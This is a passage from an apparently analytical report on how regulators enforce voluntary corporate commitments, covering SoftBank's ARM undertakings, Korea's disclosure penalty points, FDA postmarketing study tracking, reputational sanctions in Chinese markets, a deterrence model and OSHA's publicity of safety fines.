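SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, was the first bidder to use a post-offer undertaking. ARM (2016), a chip designer based in Cambridge, announced on 18 July that SoftBank would buy it for £24.4 billion and double its UK workforce within five years. SoftBank also undertook to employ more people outside the UK and to keep ARM's headquarters in Cambridge for five years. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2016), SoftBank also agreed to make ARM give undertakings on staff numbers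 and the headquarters. SoftBank attached no conditions, so a collapse in demand for chips would not have excused it from its undertakings.

The companies published a starting point so that the promise could be measured. ARM had 4,401 employees on 5 September 2016, according to City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs*. City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won "national interest" backing from Theresa May* gives the target as at least 3,498 UK employees by autumn 2021. SoftBank also undertook to keep the share of technical staff at 76.7%, so it could not reach the target by hiring many low-paid workers. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton became the independent supervisor.

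Even so, the undertaking let SoftBank increase ARM's headcount without creating jobs. IT Pro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* covered one of SoftBank's progress reports and found that some of ARM's employees had transferred from SoftBank, which the rules allowed. Slaughter and May's *A guide to takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026) points out that the Takeover Code requires companies to observe its spirit as well as its wording. But an undertaking precise enough for a supervisor to check may still differ from what the public expected.

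The undertakings also did not require SoftBank to keep the extra staff after the five-year deadline for meeting the targets.

Few bidders have followed SoftBank's example. Financier Worldwide's *The emergence of post-offer undertakings under the Takeover Code* counted only three deals with undertakings between the start of the regime in 2015 and mid-2019. Davis Polk's *UK takeovers recap* counts 57 firm offers in 2025 and 56 in 2024. If offers were about as frequent in the earlier period, only around 1% included an undertaking. Practically all offers would have included intention statements, which the code requires.

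Financier Worldwide suggests that bidders avoid undertakings because the obligations are more onerous. A bidder gains little from binding itself unless someone whose support it needs asks for a guarantee. SoftBank, for example, was buying one of Britain's best-known technology companies and wanted the prime minister to support the deal. Most bidders are under less pressure, so a system that lets companies choose whether to be bound will probably produce few binding promises.

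### South Korea's penalty points

In South Korea, the Korea Exchange (KRX) can designate a listed company as an "unfaithful disclosure corporation". KRX runs the country's main stock market, KOSPI, and a market for smaller companies, KOSDAQ. Its *Definition of Unfaithful Disclosure* covers companies that fail to make a required disclosure and companies that reverse or alter a disclosure they have already made. KRX treats the designation as self-regulation, separate from any action by the government's financial regulator.

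Cancelling an announced plan, such as a share issue, is itself a violation. The exchange does not have to show that the company was insincere, as a Chinese investigator might, or that it lacked reasonable grounds, as the Takeover Panel would. Failing to disclose important decisions is also a ground for designation, so a company cannot protect itself by keeping quiet about them.

Before designating a company, the exchange gives it time to object. A committee then normally reviews the case within ten days of the deadline for objections, and the exchange decides within three days of that meeting. The exchange can skip the committee if it considers the violation clear enough, according to KRX.

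A designated company receives penalty points based on its violation, and these determine some of the consequences. The exchange also publicises every designation. For KOSPI companies, it publishes notices in five consecutive daily market reviews and lists the company's name, points and the reason on its disclosure website for a year, according to KRX's *Designation as Unfaithful Disclosure Corporation*. On KOSDAQ, the company carries the label "Un" on stock information terminals for a month, and the exchange may train the company's disclosure staff, according to KRX. The label lets investors see the warning when they look up the share, even if they haven't read the decision.

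The exchange suspends trading in a company's shares for a day if the company receives enough penalty points. The threshold is five points according to the exchange's English-language pages, but these may be out of date. Park reported in The Asia Business Daily that the exchange put the threshold at eight in 2021, when it gave the KOSDAQ company Soribada nine points for a reversal.

Points from separate violations also add up. Soribada's nine points brought its total for the past year to 11. On KOSPI, a company that reaches 15 points within a year may become a "management item", a category for companies whose listing could be at risk. A company can therefore get through one reversal with fairly minor consequences, but the next may have much more serious ones.

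Korea Zinc, a metals company, was sanctioned after withdrawing a plan to issue new shares, which it had announced in late 2024 while fighting an alliance of Youngpoong and MBK for control of its management. The exchange preliminarily designated it an unfaithful disclosure corporation on 22 November and confirmed the decision on 11 December, with 7.5 points and a fine of 65 million won (about $45,000). The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Zinc Designated as Unfaithful Disclosure Corporation Due to Rights Offering Reversal* reports that the sanction also covered a late disclosure about a lawsuit, so it is unclear how many of the points were for the reversal.

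The exchange took only 19 days to move from its preliminary designation to a final one. It could act this quickly because the announcement and the withdrawal were both public, and it did not have to investigate why the company had changed its mind. Existing shareholders may welcome the cancellation of a share issue, since new shares dilute their holdings, but the threat of penalty points may lead a company to go ahead with a bad plan.

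Some plans take longer to check. In October 2024 the exchange gave Geumyang, a KOSPI company, ten points and a fine of 200 million won over a false or incorrect disclosure of its future business plans, made 17 months earlier in May 2023. The Asia Business Daily reported that the exchange had warned about the 15-point threshold, which Geumyang would have reached with another five points within a year.

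The points have not ended reversals. In mid-2026, the Korean news outlet Edaily called them a chronic problem on KOSDAQ. It cited a Korea Capital Market Institute analysis that found late disclosure is the main reason for designations on KOSPI, while withdrawn or modified management decisions account for a larger share on KOSDAQ. Many KOSDAQ companies are small and still growing, so some may announce plans before they have the money to carry them out.

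### The FDA's list of promised studies

In the British and Korean systems, the authority steps in mainly when a company changes its plans. The FDA, by contrast, tracks a promise from the start until it is kept or the agency agrees to drop it. When the FDA approves a medicine, some questions often remain, such as whether it causes a rare side effect or how it works in children, and the manufacturer may have to study them after the medicine is on sale.

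FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* distinguishes postmarketing requirements, which are studies that a statute or regulation obliges a company to carry out, from postmarketing commitments, which are studies that a company agrees in writing to carry out although no statute or regulation requires them. A postmarketing commitment therefore closely resembles a voluntary public commitment.

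Until 2007 the FDA could require studies after approval only in limited circumstances, so it often depended on companies' agreement. That year Congress gave it a general power to require studies of serious safety risks. A company that fails to meet such a requirement without good cause can face a fine, but breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself illegal.

Even before 2007, a company had to report to the FDA each year on any study it had been required or had agreed to do, and to give reasons if it failed to complete the study (FDA, 2005). A company can choose whether to commit to a study, but once it has, the law requires it to report what happened. Companies have no such duty for many other voluntary promises, including most climate targets.

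The FDA publishes the status of studies in an online database, using standard labels.

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Pending | The study has not begun, but it is not yet late |
| Ongoing | The study is on or ahead of its original schedule |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule |
| Terminated | The company ended the study early and has not yet submitted a final report |
| Submitted | The company has sent a final report, and the FDA has not yet decided whether it is enough |
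| Fulfilled | The FDA has decided that the company did what it had to do |
| Released | The FDA has dropped the obligation because the study is no longer feasible or useful |

The labels measure progress against the original schedule, so a company cannot make a late study look punctual by setting a new date. They also make it hard for a commitment to lapse unnoticed, as many of the emissions targets due in 2020 did. According to the FDA's notice of its latest annual report, a company must keep reporting until the agency decides that the company has fulfilled the obligation or that the study is no longer feasible or useful. The company supplies most of the information for that decision.

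The list is fairer than the Korean system to companies that fail in good faith. If a company agrees to test a drug in patients with a rare disease but cannot find enough of them, it can explain this in its annual report, and the FDA can release it from the commitment without calling the failure a breach. Readers can still see that the study never produced an answer.

Most open postmarketing studies are on schedule. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports that 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements (70%) and 307 of 386 open commitments (80%) were on schedule in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

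Companies did better on the voluntary commitments, which the FDA cannot enforce with fines, but this may be because those studies were easier. The FDA uses its legal power for questions about serious safety risks, which may need larger and slower trials. Companies can also decline to commit to a study that they expect to struggle with. Showing that companies take voluntary promises more seriously would require comparing similar studies in the two classes.

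The percentages also cover only open studies, so they don't measure the share of promises that companies eventually keep. RAPS reports that the FDA has set an average of 299 new requirements a year since fiscal year 2018, and that companies have fulfilled a larger share of the older ones. One would expect this if many of the studies take years.

The FDA publishes its annual totals slowly. It announced its report on the 2024 fiscal year in 2026, more than a year after the period ended. It has also been tracking a separate backlog of about 1,550 older studies for much longer, and its review based on data from late 2024 was the seventeenth of that backlog.

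## Why might a sanction without a fine change a company's conduct?

A sanction without a fine can still cost a company money because of how other people react to it. Investors, customers and lenders may trust the company less, and managers named in the sanction may struggle to find their next job. Investors may also use the official finding in court. The company may take the sanction as a warning of a heavier penalty to come, and other companies may learn from it what the regulator expects. Each of these effects depends on conditions that are often missing.

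### Loss of trust

An official criticism costs a company money if the people it deals with start to demand better terms. Lenders may charge more interest, for example, or investors may pay less for new shares. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) studied penalties announced by Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange. They found that the damage to a firm's reputation cost its shareholders nearly nine times as much as the fine.

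However, the firms suffered this damage only when they had harmed their own customers or investors. When they had harmed outsiders, for example through money laundering, the announcement did not affect their share price. Their customers had lost nothing and so had little reason to change how they dealt with the firm.

This is a serious limit for public commitments. Investors hurt by a broken promise to buy shares can respond by selling, but a broken promise to cut emissions or test an AI model mostly endangers people who have no dealings with the company. In a column for VoxEU, the same researchers conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against outsiders. A warning alone would then be least suited to promises that protect the public. It may also do less damage even when the victims are customers, because the British cases all involved fines or compensation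 orders.

Investors and lenders also have to notice the sanction and take it seriously. Liebman and Milhaupt (2008), in *Reputational Sanctions in China's Securities Market*, interviewed officials, lawyers, bankers and a chief executive about public criticism by the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. One lawyer said investors would think misconduct "is no big deal unless the government cares". The exchanges also gave the names of criticised companies to the central bank so that commercial banks would know about them, which could affect loan terms. A company with a poor reputation and no need to borrow or sell shares has much less to lose from public criticism.

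### Managers' careers

A sanction can also affect the people who decide whether to keep a commitment. Liebman and Milhaupt found that directors often asked the exchanges to criticise the company but not them. Some independent directors were academics or well-known people who feared for their public standing. Heads of state-owned companies often moved on to government posts, and criticism could damage their prospects there. Criticism could also affect managers' pay, because the CSRC barred anyone an exchange had publicly criticised in the previous three years from benefiting from a listed company's share incentive plan.

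Managers may care about their reputations even when no money is at stake. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes interviews with executives of large corporations that had been through publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing. Few of the companies had suffered serious financial damage, but the executives cared deeply about the bad publicity and valued a good reputation for its own sake.

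This pressure is weak if the manager has no career to protect, for example because she controls the company or is about to retire. It also fails if the sanction reaches the wrong people. Liebman and Milhaupt interviewed the chief executive of a company that the Shenzhen exchange was considering criticising. The exchange had listed the current directors as possible targets, although none of them had been at the company when the misconduct occurred. Long-term promises such as emissions targets are particularly prone to this problem, because the managers who make them can expect to leave before the deadline.

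### The enforcement pyramid

Companies may also take a warning seriously because they fear what will happen if they ignore it. Ayres and Braithwaite used this idea in a model called the enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade the company to comply. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning letter, and if that fails, it imposes a fine. In their example, the next steps are criminal prosecution, temporary closure or suspension of the company's licence, and finally permanent loss of the licence. The regulator stops escalating when the company complies, so most cases should end near the base.

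The pyramid builds on tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates, and forgives once the other side cooperates again. The political scientist John Scholz applied this to regulation. A regulator that starts with persuasion benefits from cooperating with willing companies, and a persistent cheat can exploit its trust only once. Ayres and Braithwaite add that treating well-meaning managers as crooks insults them and encourages them to resist.

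Penalties between a warning and the loss of a licence make a regulator's threats believable. Some regulators' only effective power is to withdraw a licence, which would take a television station off the air. This is so drastic that it is politically possible only for the most extraordinary offences, and the station can ignore the threat. A regulator that can also impose a modest fine has a next step it could take.

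Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that regulators with harsher powers at the top can rely more on persuasion. They cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, which identified a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks but preferred to drop hints. The study could not measure which agencies achieved their goals, so it shows only that an agency with great power can enforce gently.

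The threat fails if the regulator has no harsher sanction it is willing to use. It also fails if the company doesn't expect to deal with the regulator again. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will not work on a purely profit-seeking offender in a one-off encounter, such as someone who breaks customs rules in a foreign country. An executive who makes a single promise to buy shares and then leaves the industry is in a similar position.

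### Evidence for investors

Wu recommends supervisory measures as evidence for investors, and these help most if officials have investigated why the promise failed. A warning letter that only records that an executive bought no shares by the deadline repeats public information and does not help investors show in court that she was insincere.

Investors also need a practical way to sue. Armour and colleagues explain that securities lawsuits were almost unknown in Britain because the law lacked procedures for class actions, in which many investors sue together. A regulator's finding was therefore unlikely to lead to private claims there.

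Which authority issues the sanction can also matter. Some Chinese lawyers told Liebman and Milhaupt that investors could not base a lawsuit on a stock exchange's criticism. If so, the CSRC could spare a company the risk of litigation by leaving the case to the exchange. Other lawyers disagreed, and few listed companies worried much about civil claims at the time.

### Lessons for other companies

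A published warning also shows other companies how the regulator interprets its rules. For example, if the regulator rejects an executive's excuse that she had trouble raising money, others will know not to rely on it.

Seeing the regulator act may also persuade companies to keep their commitments if they would rather comply but don't want to lose out to cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on price controls in the United States during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. His estimate is based on wartime price controls, so it may not apply to voluntary promises.

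However, a sanction may encourage other companies to hide their failures. The chief executive who spoke to Liebman and Milhaupt said that her new management team had itself revealed the company's past failure to disclose loan guarantees. If the exchange punished the company, she argued, "others will be encouraged to cover up". She had an obvious interest in saying this, but if a regulator warns only the companies that admit to missing a target, others do have a good reason to let their targets lapse quietly. They may also avoid making firm promises at all, as most bidders for British companies have done.

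### A simple model

A simple model shows how these costs combine. Suppose a company cares only about money. It gains by breaking a commitment if:

S > p × (R + e × F + D)

The left side is what the company saves, and the right side is what it can expect to lose. The table defines each symbol and gives invented values for one example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | What the company saves by breaking the commitment | 10 million yuan |
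| p | The chance that the regulator acts on the breach | Varies |
| R | The cost of the damage to the company's reputation if the regulator acts | 6 million yuan |
| e | The chance that the regulator escalates after its first sanction | Varies |
| F | The later penalty if it escalates | 40 million yuan |
| D | The added damages the company expects to pay investors if the regulator acts | 2 million yuan |

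If p is 0.5 and e is 0.25, the expected loss is 0.5 × (6 + 0.25 × 40 + 2), or 9 million yuan. Breaking the commitment saves the company 10 million, so its expected gain is 1 million. The next table gives the expected loss, in millions of yuan, for other values of p and e. The company keeps the commitment only where the expected loss is above 10 million.

| | e = 0 | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
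| p = 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| p = 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| p = 0.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 22.4 |

To deter the company in this example, the regulator must be likely both to act and to escalate. If it never escalates, the company loses at most 8 million yuan, even if the regulator is certain to act. If p is only 0.2, the company still gains by breaking its commitment even if escalation is certain, because the expected loss is 9.6 million yuan.

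In the model, a warning can also work after the company has broken its commitment. Suppose p is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the company breaks the commitment and then receives a warning. The damage to its reputation is already done, but it now faces a 50% chance of a 40 million yuan penalty. If it can avoid that penalty by spending 10 million yuan to keep the commitment late, it should do so.

But a company that expects this kind of leniency has a reason to wait until it gets caught, because four times out of five the regulator will not act and the company will never have to spend the money. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a similar problem in environmental and safety regulation, where companies can gain by delaying compliance and negotiating. They propose using rising penalties and more frequent inspections to deter delay. For public commitments, a list of deadlines like the FDA's could raise p by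 making breaches easier to notice.

The model leaves out managers' careers and their sense of duty. A manager who fears for her reputation may keep a commitment that her company would profit from breaking. A manager may also break a commitment that the company should keep, if she benefits now and the warning will go to her successor.

### What the Shanghai executives saved

The two awards in the Shanghai share-purchase case totaled about 784,000 yuan, only about 0.26% of the 300 million yuan promised. This ratio overstates what the executives gained by breaking the promise, because keeping it would have given them shares in return for their money.

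By breaking the promise, the executives really saved only the amount of any fall in the value of those shares, plus the cost of borrowing or tying up the money. If the shares had lost 20% of their value, for example, the executives would have avoided a loss of 60 million yuan, and the awards would equal about 1.3% of that. If the shares had risen by more than the cost of the money, the executives would have missed out on a profit.

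Other investors may also sue, which could increase the total awarded. Even so, two awards of this size would do little to deter someone who expected the share price to fall sharply. The ratio also excludes anything the executives gained from the announcement, such as a higher price for shares they already owned.

### Can companies treat warnings as costless?

A company could ignore a warning letter. *The effects of reputational sanctions on culpable firms* (2023), a study of public criticism in China, describes such criticism as a weak, if not ineffective, instrument. In the model, R and D may be close to zero for a company with a poor reputation and little fear of lawsuits, which would leave only the threat of a later penalty.

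Ayres and Braithwaite would reply that a warning doesn't need to hurt, because a company that ignores it faces a sanction that does. This works only if the regulator escalates, and Wu's count of 509 announced measures and three penalties suggests that the CSRC rarely does. If each penalty had followed a warning, e would be about 0.6%, and the threat of a 40 million yuan penalty would add only about 0.24 million yuan to the cost of a warning. Even this estimate may be too high, because the CSRC based those penalties on false reports and an illegal sale. But it also leaves out discipline by the stock exchanges, which can be harsher after a CSRC measure.

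A sanction that automatically triggers a further consequence can make up for a regulator's reluctance to escalate. Liebman and Milhaupt describe Chinese rules from 2006 that barred a company from publicly issuing new shares for a year after an exchange publicly criticised it or any of its current directors or senior managers. Officials did not have to open another case, so the consequence was almost certain. But the bar mattered only to companies that wanted to issue shares, and it applied after public criticism by an exchange, which is harsher than a warning letter.

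Many companies clearly expected public criticism to harm them, because they lobbied the exchanges to avoid it. In 2005 the Shanghai exchange publicly criticised 18 companies and dropped about ten other cases after telling the companies that it planned to criticise them. Liebman and Milhaupt could not tell how often the exchanges dropped cases because of a good defence and how often because of influence. If influence works, well-connected companies are less likely to be criticised and have less reason to keep their commitments.

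## Do warnings and public criticism change behaviour?

Public criticism often lowers a company's share price, but there is little evidence that the company then behaves better. There is stronger evidence that other companies improve their conduct after a regulator publicly punishes a peer. However, nearly all of the studies concern broken rules rather than broken commitments, and many of the sanctions they cover came with a fine.

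A fall in the share price shows that investors value the company less. This gives managers a reason to behave better, but they may not act on it. The loss also falls on shareholders, who may be the people the misconduct harmed. If executives break a promise to buy shares and the price drops when the exchange criticises them, investors who believed the promise lose money again.

### How an event study works

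Researchers usually measure the price reaction with an event study. They first use earlier prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. Liebman and Milhaupt, for example, used about 240 days of prices, ending roughly a week before each announcement. This gives an expected return for any later day:

expected return = a + b × market return

Here a is the share's usual return on a day when the market does not move, and b measures how strongly the share follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market falls by 1% on the day of the announcement, the share's expected return is −1.2%. If the share actually falls by 4%, its abnormal return is −2.8%. Researchers average the abnormal returns across companies for each day around the announcement, then add up these daily averages to get the cumulative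 abnormal return.

The method measures the effect of a sanction only if investors did not expect it. The Chinese exchanges told companies in advance that they planned to criticise them, so the news could leak before the announcement. If it did, part of the price fall would come before the days the researchers measured, and they would underestimate the effect.

In some Chinese studies that Liebman and Milhaupt review, public criticism by stock exchanges lowered share prices more than sanctions from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) did, although the CSRC has greater powers. The researchers suggested that investors usually knew about a CSRC investigation long before it ended. A small price reaction is therefore weak evidence that a sanction is mild. Another study, covering 1999 to 2005, found that CSRC sanctions lowered prices more.

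### Share prices after public criticism

The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges issued 258 public criticisms between 2001 and 2006. Liebman and Milhaupt measured how share prices reacted to the criticisms for the most serious misconduct, such as hiding important information, and to the companies' own first disclosures of that misconduct. The disclosures came an average of 46 days before the criticism in Shanghai and 67 days before it in Shenzhen.

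| Event | Number of cases | Abnormal return over three days | Abnormal return over five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism by the Shanghai exchange | 68 | −2.07% | −2.72% |
| Criticism by the Shenzhen exchange | 98 | −0.96% | −0.58% (not statistically significant) |
| First disclosure by a Shanghai-listed company | 90 | −3.68% | −4.21% |
| First disclosure by a Shenzhen-listed company | 140 | −3.64% | −3.96% |

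A company worth 2 billion yuan would lose about 41 million yuan in market value in the three-day fall after the Shanghai exchange criticised it. Share prices fell more on news of the misconduct than on the criticism, but they usually fell again when the exchange acted. Liebman and Milhaupt conclude that investors learned something new from the criticism. Their interviews suggest it was that an official body had investigated the company and found it at fault.

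Liebman and Milhaupt consider two other explanations. One is that investors may have taken criticism as a sign that a company had lost its political protection. About 58% of the companies criticised for serious misconduct were private, although state-owned companies made up around 60% of the market. Liebman and Milhaupt reply that the exchanges also criticised important state-owned companies, including China Eastern Airlines. The exchanges were therefore willing to act against some powerful companies, but investors could still have seen criticism of a private company as a sign of political weakness.

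Investors might also have sold in response to any bad news from an official body, without thinking about what it meant. In that case the price should have recovered quickly, but it stayed low for the 20 days that Liebman and Milhaupt followed it, which makes a brief panic unlikely.

The price reaction also reflects both damage to a company's reputation and legal consequences, such as the one-year bar on publicly issuing new shares. Liebman and Milhaupt could not separate the two. An exchange that criticised companies without triggering such a bar might therefore see a smaller reaction.

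These results are for a harsher sanction than most promisors face. The Shanghai exchange now uses the term "public condemnation" for what Liebman and Milhaupt call public criticism (*gongkai qianze*). This sanction is one grade above the exchange's usual starting sanction for a broken commitment. *Reputational Sanctions as A Self-regulatory Tool of China's Stock Exchanges*, a study of how the exchanges used public criticism from 2013 to 2018, describes it as one of their most severe measures.

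There is less evidence on warnings. Liebman and Milhaupt cite a study by Mao Zhirong and Wu Linyang of sanctions from 1993 to 2001, which found that public sanctions moved share prices but non-public sanctions and warnings did not. Investors cannot react to a letter they don't know about, so this result does not show how they would react to a warning letter that the CSRC publishes.

Publicity can cause a much larger fall in share price when investors expect a penalty to follow. Angela Zhang's *Strategic Public Shaming* examines the National Development and Reform Commission, which then enforced part of China's antitrust law. How the agency publicised an investigation depended partly on how well the company cooperated. When it publicised one, the company's share price fell significantly. Biostime, an infant formula maker under investigation in 2013, had a cumulative abnormal return of −22%.

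Investors in Biostime probably expected a fine and perhaps lower prices for its products, so the publicity may not have caused the whole loss. The agency also chose which companies to publicise based on their behaviour, so these companies might have done worse even without the publicity. But companies that see that publicity depends on cooperation have a reason to cooperate, even if the agency keeps their cases quiet and they never appear in an event study.

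### Why a later study found weaker effects

Robin Hui Huang and Linhan Zhang reached a less favourable conclusion in *The effects of reputational sanctions on culpable firms*, which covers public criticism by the two exchanges from 2013 to 2018. Share prices again fell on average when an exchange criticised a company. But the fall was statistically significant only for companies that relied on outside financing and for non-state-owned companies. It was not significant if the company had revealed the misconduct itself before the exchange criticised it.

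Huang and Zhang also found that public criticism did not strongly deter misconduct or produce the long-term increase in company value that one might expect if it had led to better management.

Much of this is compatible with the earlier study. Liebman and Milhaupt found that share prices fell on average, which leaves room for large differences between companies, and they expected such differences. The chief executive of a private company told them that banks and local governments would help a state-owned company in trouble but not hers. A company that needs outside financing also has more to lose from criticism.

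The two studies also measured different things. Liebman and Milhaupt concluded that criticism matters because it lowers share prices and because executives fear it. Huang and Zhang tested whether criticism improves companies and found little sign that it does. Both conclusions can be true if criticism hurts shareholders but doesn't change what managers do.

The studies seem to disagree about companies that had already disclosed their misconduct. Liebman and Milhaupt found that share prices fell again when the exchange criticised these companies, while Huang and Zhang found no significant fall. This may be because Liebman and Milhaupt report only one average for each exchange, which could hide cases where the criticism added nothing. The earlier disclosures may also have been less complete, leaving the exchange more to reveal.

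A change in the market between the two periods cannot fully explain the disagreement. Dong Jun's study of exchange criticism in 2001 and 2002, which Liebman and Milhaupt cite, also found no significant price reaction when the misconduct was already public.

Investors often learn that a company has broken a public commitment before a regulator acts. In the Shanghai share-purchase case, the company announced that its two executives had bought nothing, and the warning letters came almost three weeks later. If Huang and Zhang are right, a warning that only confirms such a failure will barely move the share price. A warning could have more effect if officials had investigated and found something new, such as evidence that the executives never had the money.

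### Do companies behave better after criticism?

Liebman and Milhaupt did not test whether companies reformed after an exchange criticised them, because they lacked detailed information about each company. Their figures on repeated criticism still allow a rough check. The percentages below are calculated from their counts and the average number of companies on each exchange.

| 2001 to 2006 | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
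|---|---|---|
| Average number of listed companies | 775 | 525 |
| Companies with at least one public criticism | 89 (11%) | 116 (22%) |
| Companies with more than one, as a share of those with at least one | 17 (19%) | 24 (21%) |

About a fifth of the publicly criticised companies received at least one more public criticism within the six years. Some of the others had little time left to offend again, and the exchanges later delisted 14 of them. If public criticism usually reformed companies, one would expect fewer repeats. Liebman and Milhaupt take the repeats as evidence that criticism did not deter enough misconduct.

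Criticism may still have had an effect despite these figures. Companies that break the rules once are probably worse managed than others, and they might have offended even more without the criticism. A second criticism can also concern misconduct from before the first, because investigating one problem may lead an exchange to another. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar ones that broke the rules but were not criticised.

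The threat of criticism may change conduct more than the criticism itself. Liebman and Milhaupt think that at least some companies disclosed their misconduct because they feared criticism, since they disclosed it only weeks before the exchange acted. A lawyer also told them that the Shenzhen exchange had once pressed a company to finish a corporate restructuring sooner by threatening to criticise it publicly over an unrelated matter.

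The threat might work better because the company can still protect its reputation by doing what the exchange wants. Once the exchange has published its criticism, much of the harm is done, and the company gains less by complying. A regulator that wants an executive to keep a promise may therefore do better to tell her privately that it will publish a warning in a month unless she does. A drawback of the private threat is that investors learn nothing in the meantime.

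### Do other companies learn from a punishment?

A sanction that does little to reform the offender could still be worthwhile if it deters others. D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2022) tested for this deterrent effect in *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, using Chinese punishments for the misuse of loan guarantees.

A listed company guarantees a loan by promising to repay the bank if the borrower cannot. This can help a sound business borrow. But a controlling shareholder can abuse it by having the listed company guarantee a loan to another business he owns, then spending the money on a project that mainly benefits himself. If the project fails, the listed company has to repay the bank, and its other shareholders bear part of the loss.

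D'Acunto and colleagues found 276 punishments for irregular guarantees between 1997 and 2018. They examined whether, after authorities first punished a state-owned company in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province), other state-owned companies based there reduced their guarantees.

Comparing guarantees only before and after the punishment could mislead. A local recession, for example, might both expose bad guarantees and make every company more cautious. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore compared local state-owned companies with local companies the state did not own, which faced the same economy. They made the same comparison in other prefectures, in case state-owned companies were cutting guarantees everywhere. The table illustrates the method with invented changes in guarantees, in percentage points of company assets.

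| | State-owned companies | Other companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefecture where authorities punished a state-owned company | −3.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Other prefectures | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The estimated effect in this example is the difference between −2.5 and −0.1, or −2.4 percentage points. D'Acunto and colleagues report an effect of this size, although their estimates range from 1.5 to 3.3 points depending on the statistical model. State-owned companies near the offender also became less likely to have guarantees worth more than 10% of their assets. Before the punishments, guarantees at state-owned and other local companies had followed similar trends, which supports the comparison.

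The reaction depended on who ran the company. Chief executives within two years of compulsory retirement did not respond, perhaps because they had less of a career to lose. Younger ones did, even though authorities were about equally likely to punish both groups' companies. Chief executives who had taken over shortly before the punishment also reacted more, probably because their predecessors had approved the guarantees, so they could cut them without admitting a mistake.

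State-owned companies also cut their guarantees more when the offender's share price had fallen further. This is some of the best evidence that price reactions can affect conduct, even if mainly that of other companies. All listed companies could see the same share prices, so D'Acunto and colleagues argue that the punishment made a stronger impression on those close to the offender.

The effect of punishment also depended on who owned the punished company. When the authorities punished a company that the state did not own, other local companies did not significantly change their guarantees. The Chinese exchanges criticised private companies more often than state-owned ones between 2001 and 2006, so much of that criticism may have had little effect on other companies.

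Another possible explanation is that local politicians told the managers of state-owned companies to cut guarantees after a punishment. This is less likely because D'Acunto and colleagues found similar results whether politicians visited companies more or less often. They also acknowledge that authorities did not choose the time and place of punishments at random, so the results show that punishments caused the cuts only if no unmeasured factor explains both.

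Companies cut legal guarantees as well as illegal ones, so fewer guarantees do not necessarily mean less fraud. Private businesses connected to these companies found it harder to borrow, and some of those businesses may have been sound. However, the state-owned companies became more productive while investing less, which suggests they had been wasting some of their money.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of a warning. In one case, officials fined a liquor company 400,000 yuan and its chairman 50,000 yuan, and also sent warning letters to him and other board members. About 43% of the punishments came from the stock exchanges, which, according to Liebman and Milhaupt, rarely if ever imposed fines in the early 2000s. Many of the companies in the sample may therefore have received only criticism. But full details were available for only a small minority of cases, and D'Acunto and colleagues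 do not report separate results for punishments without a fine.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence on publicity comes from workplace safety in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers who break safety rules. In 2009 it began issuing press releases in all its regions about inspections that led to fines above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied how other workplaces responded.

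OSHA sent the press releases to local newspapers and trade publications. In April 2009, for example, it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, which was above the $40,000 cutoff the region already used. Its press release described the plant's missing guardrails and unsafe wiring, and the local newspaper published the story the same day.

Johnson used the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine, a method economists call regression discontinuity. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA would normally publicise only the larger fine. If nearby workplaces improve more after fines just above the cutoff than after fines just below it, publicity is the likely cause. The method works well here because OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoffs, so employers had no reason to bargain for a fine just below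 them.

In a draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) reported that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73%, at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) gives the reduction as about 36% within ten kilometres and around 30% within 50 kilometres. The smaller effect over longer distances is consistent with managers learning about the offender from local news.

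Johnson also found fewer serious accidents at nearby workplaces. This makes it harder to argue that employers had only become better at hiding violations from inspectors.

The most widely quoted result is that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. This is possible because one press release reaches many workplaces. In slides about the study, Johnson (2022) says that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them. At that rate, a press release would have to improve about 280 workplaces to match 210 inspections.

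However, the figure depends on how researchers calculate it. The 2017 draft conservatively estimated at least 40 inspections. Even that would be valuable to an agency with few inspectors. OSHA and the equivalent state agencies inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules in 2016.

Press releases led to substantial improvements at workplaces in areas with strong labour unions, even those whose own staff were not in a union, but not in areas with weak unions. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in unions and whether state law limited unions' power to collect fees. According to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the likely reason is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions and unions make it easier to press those demands. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

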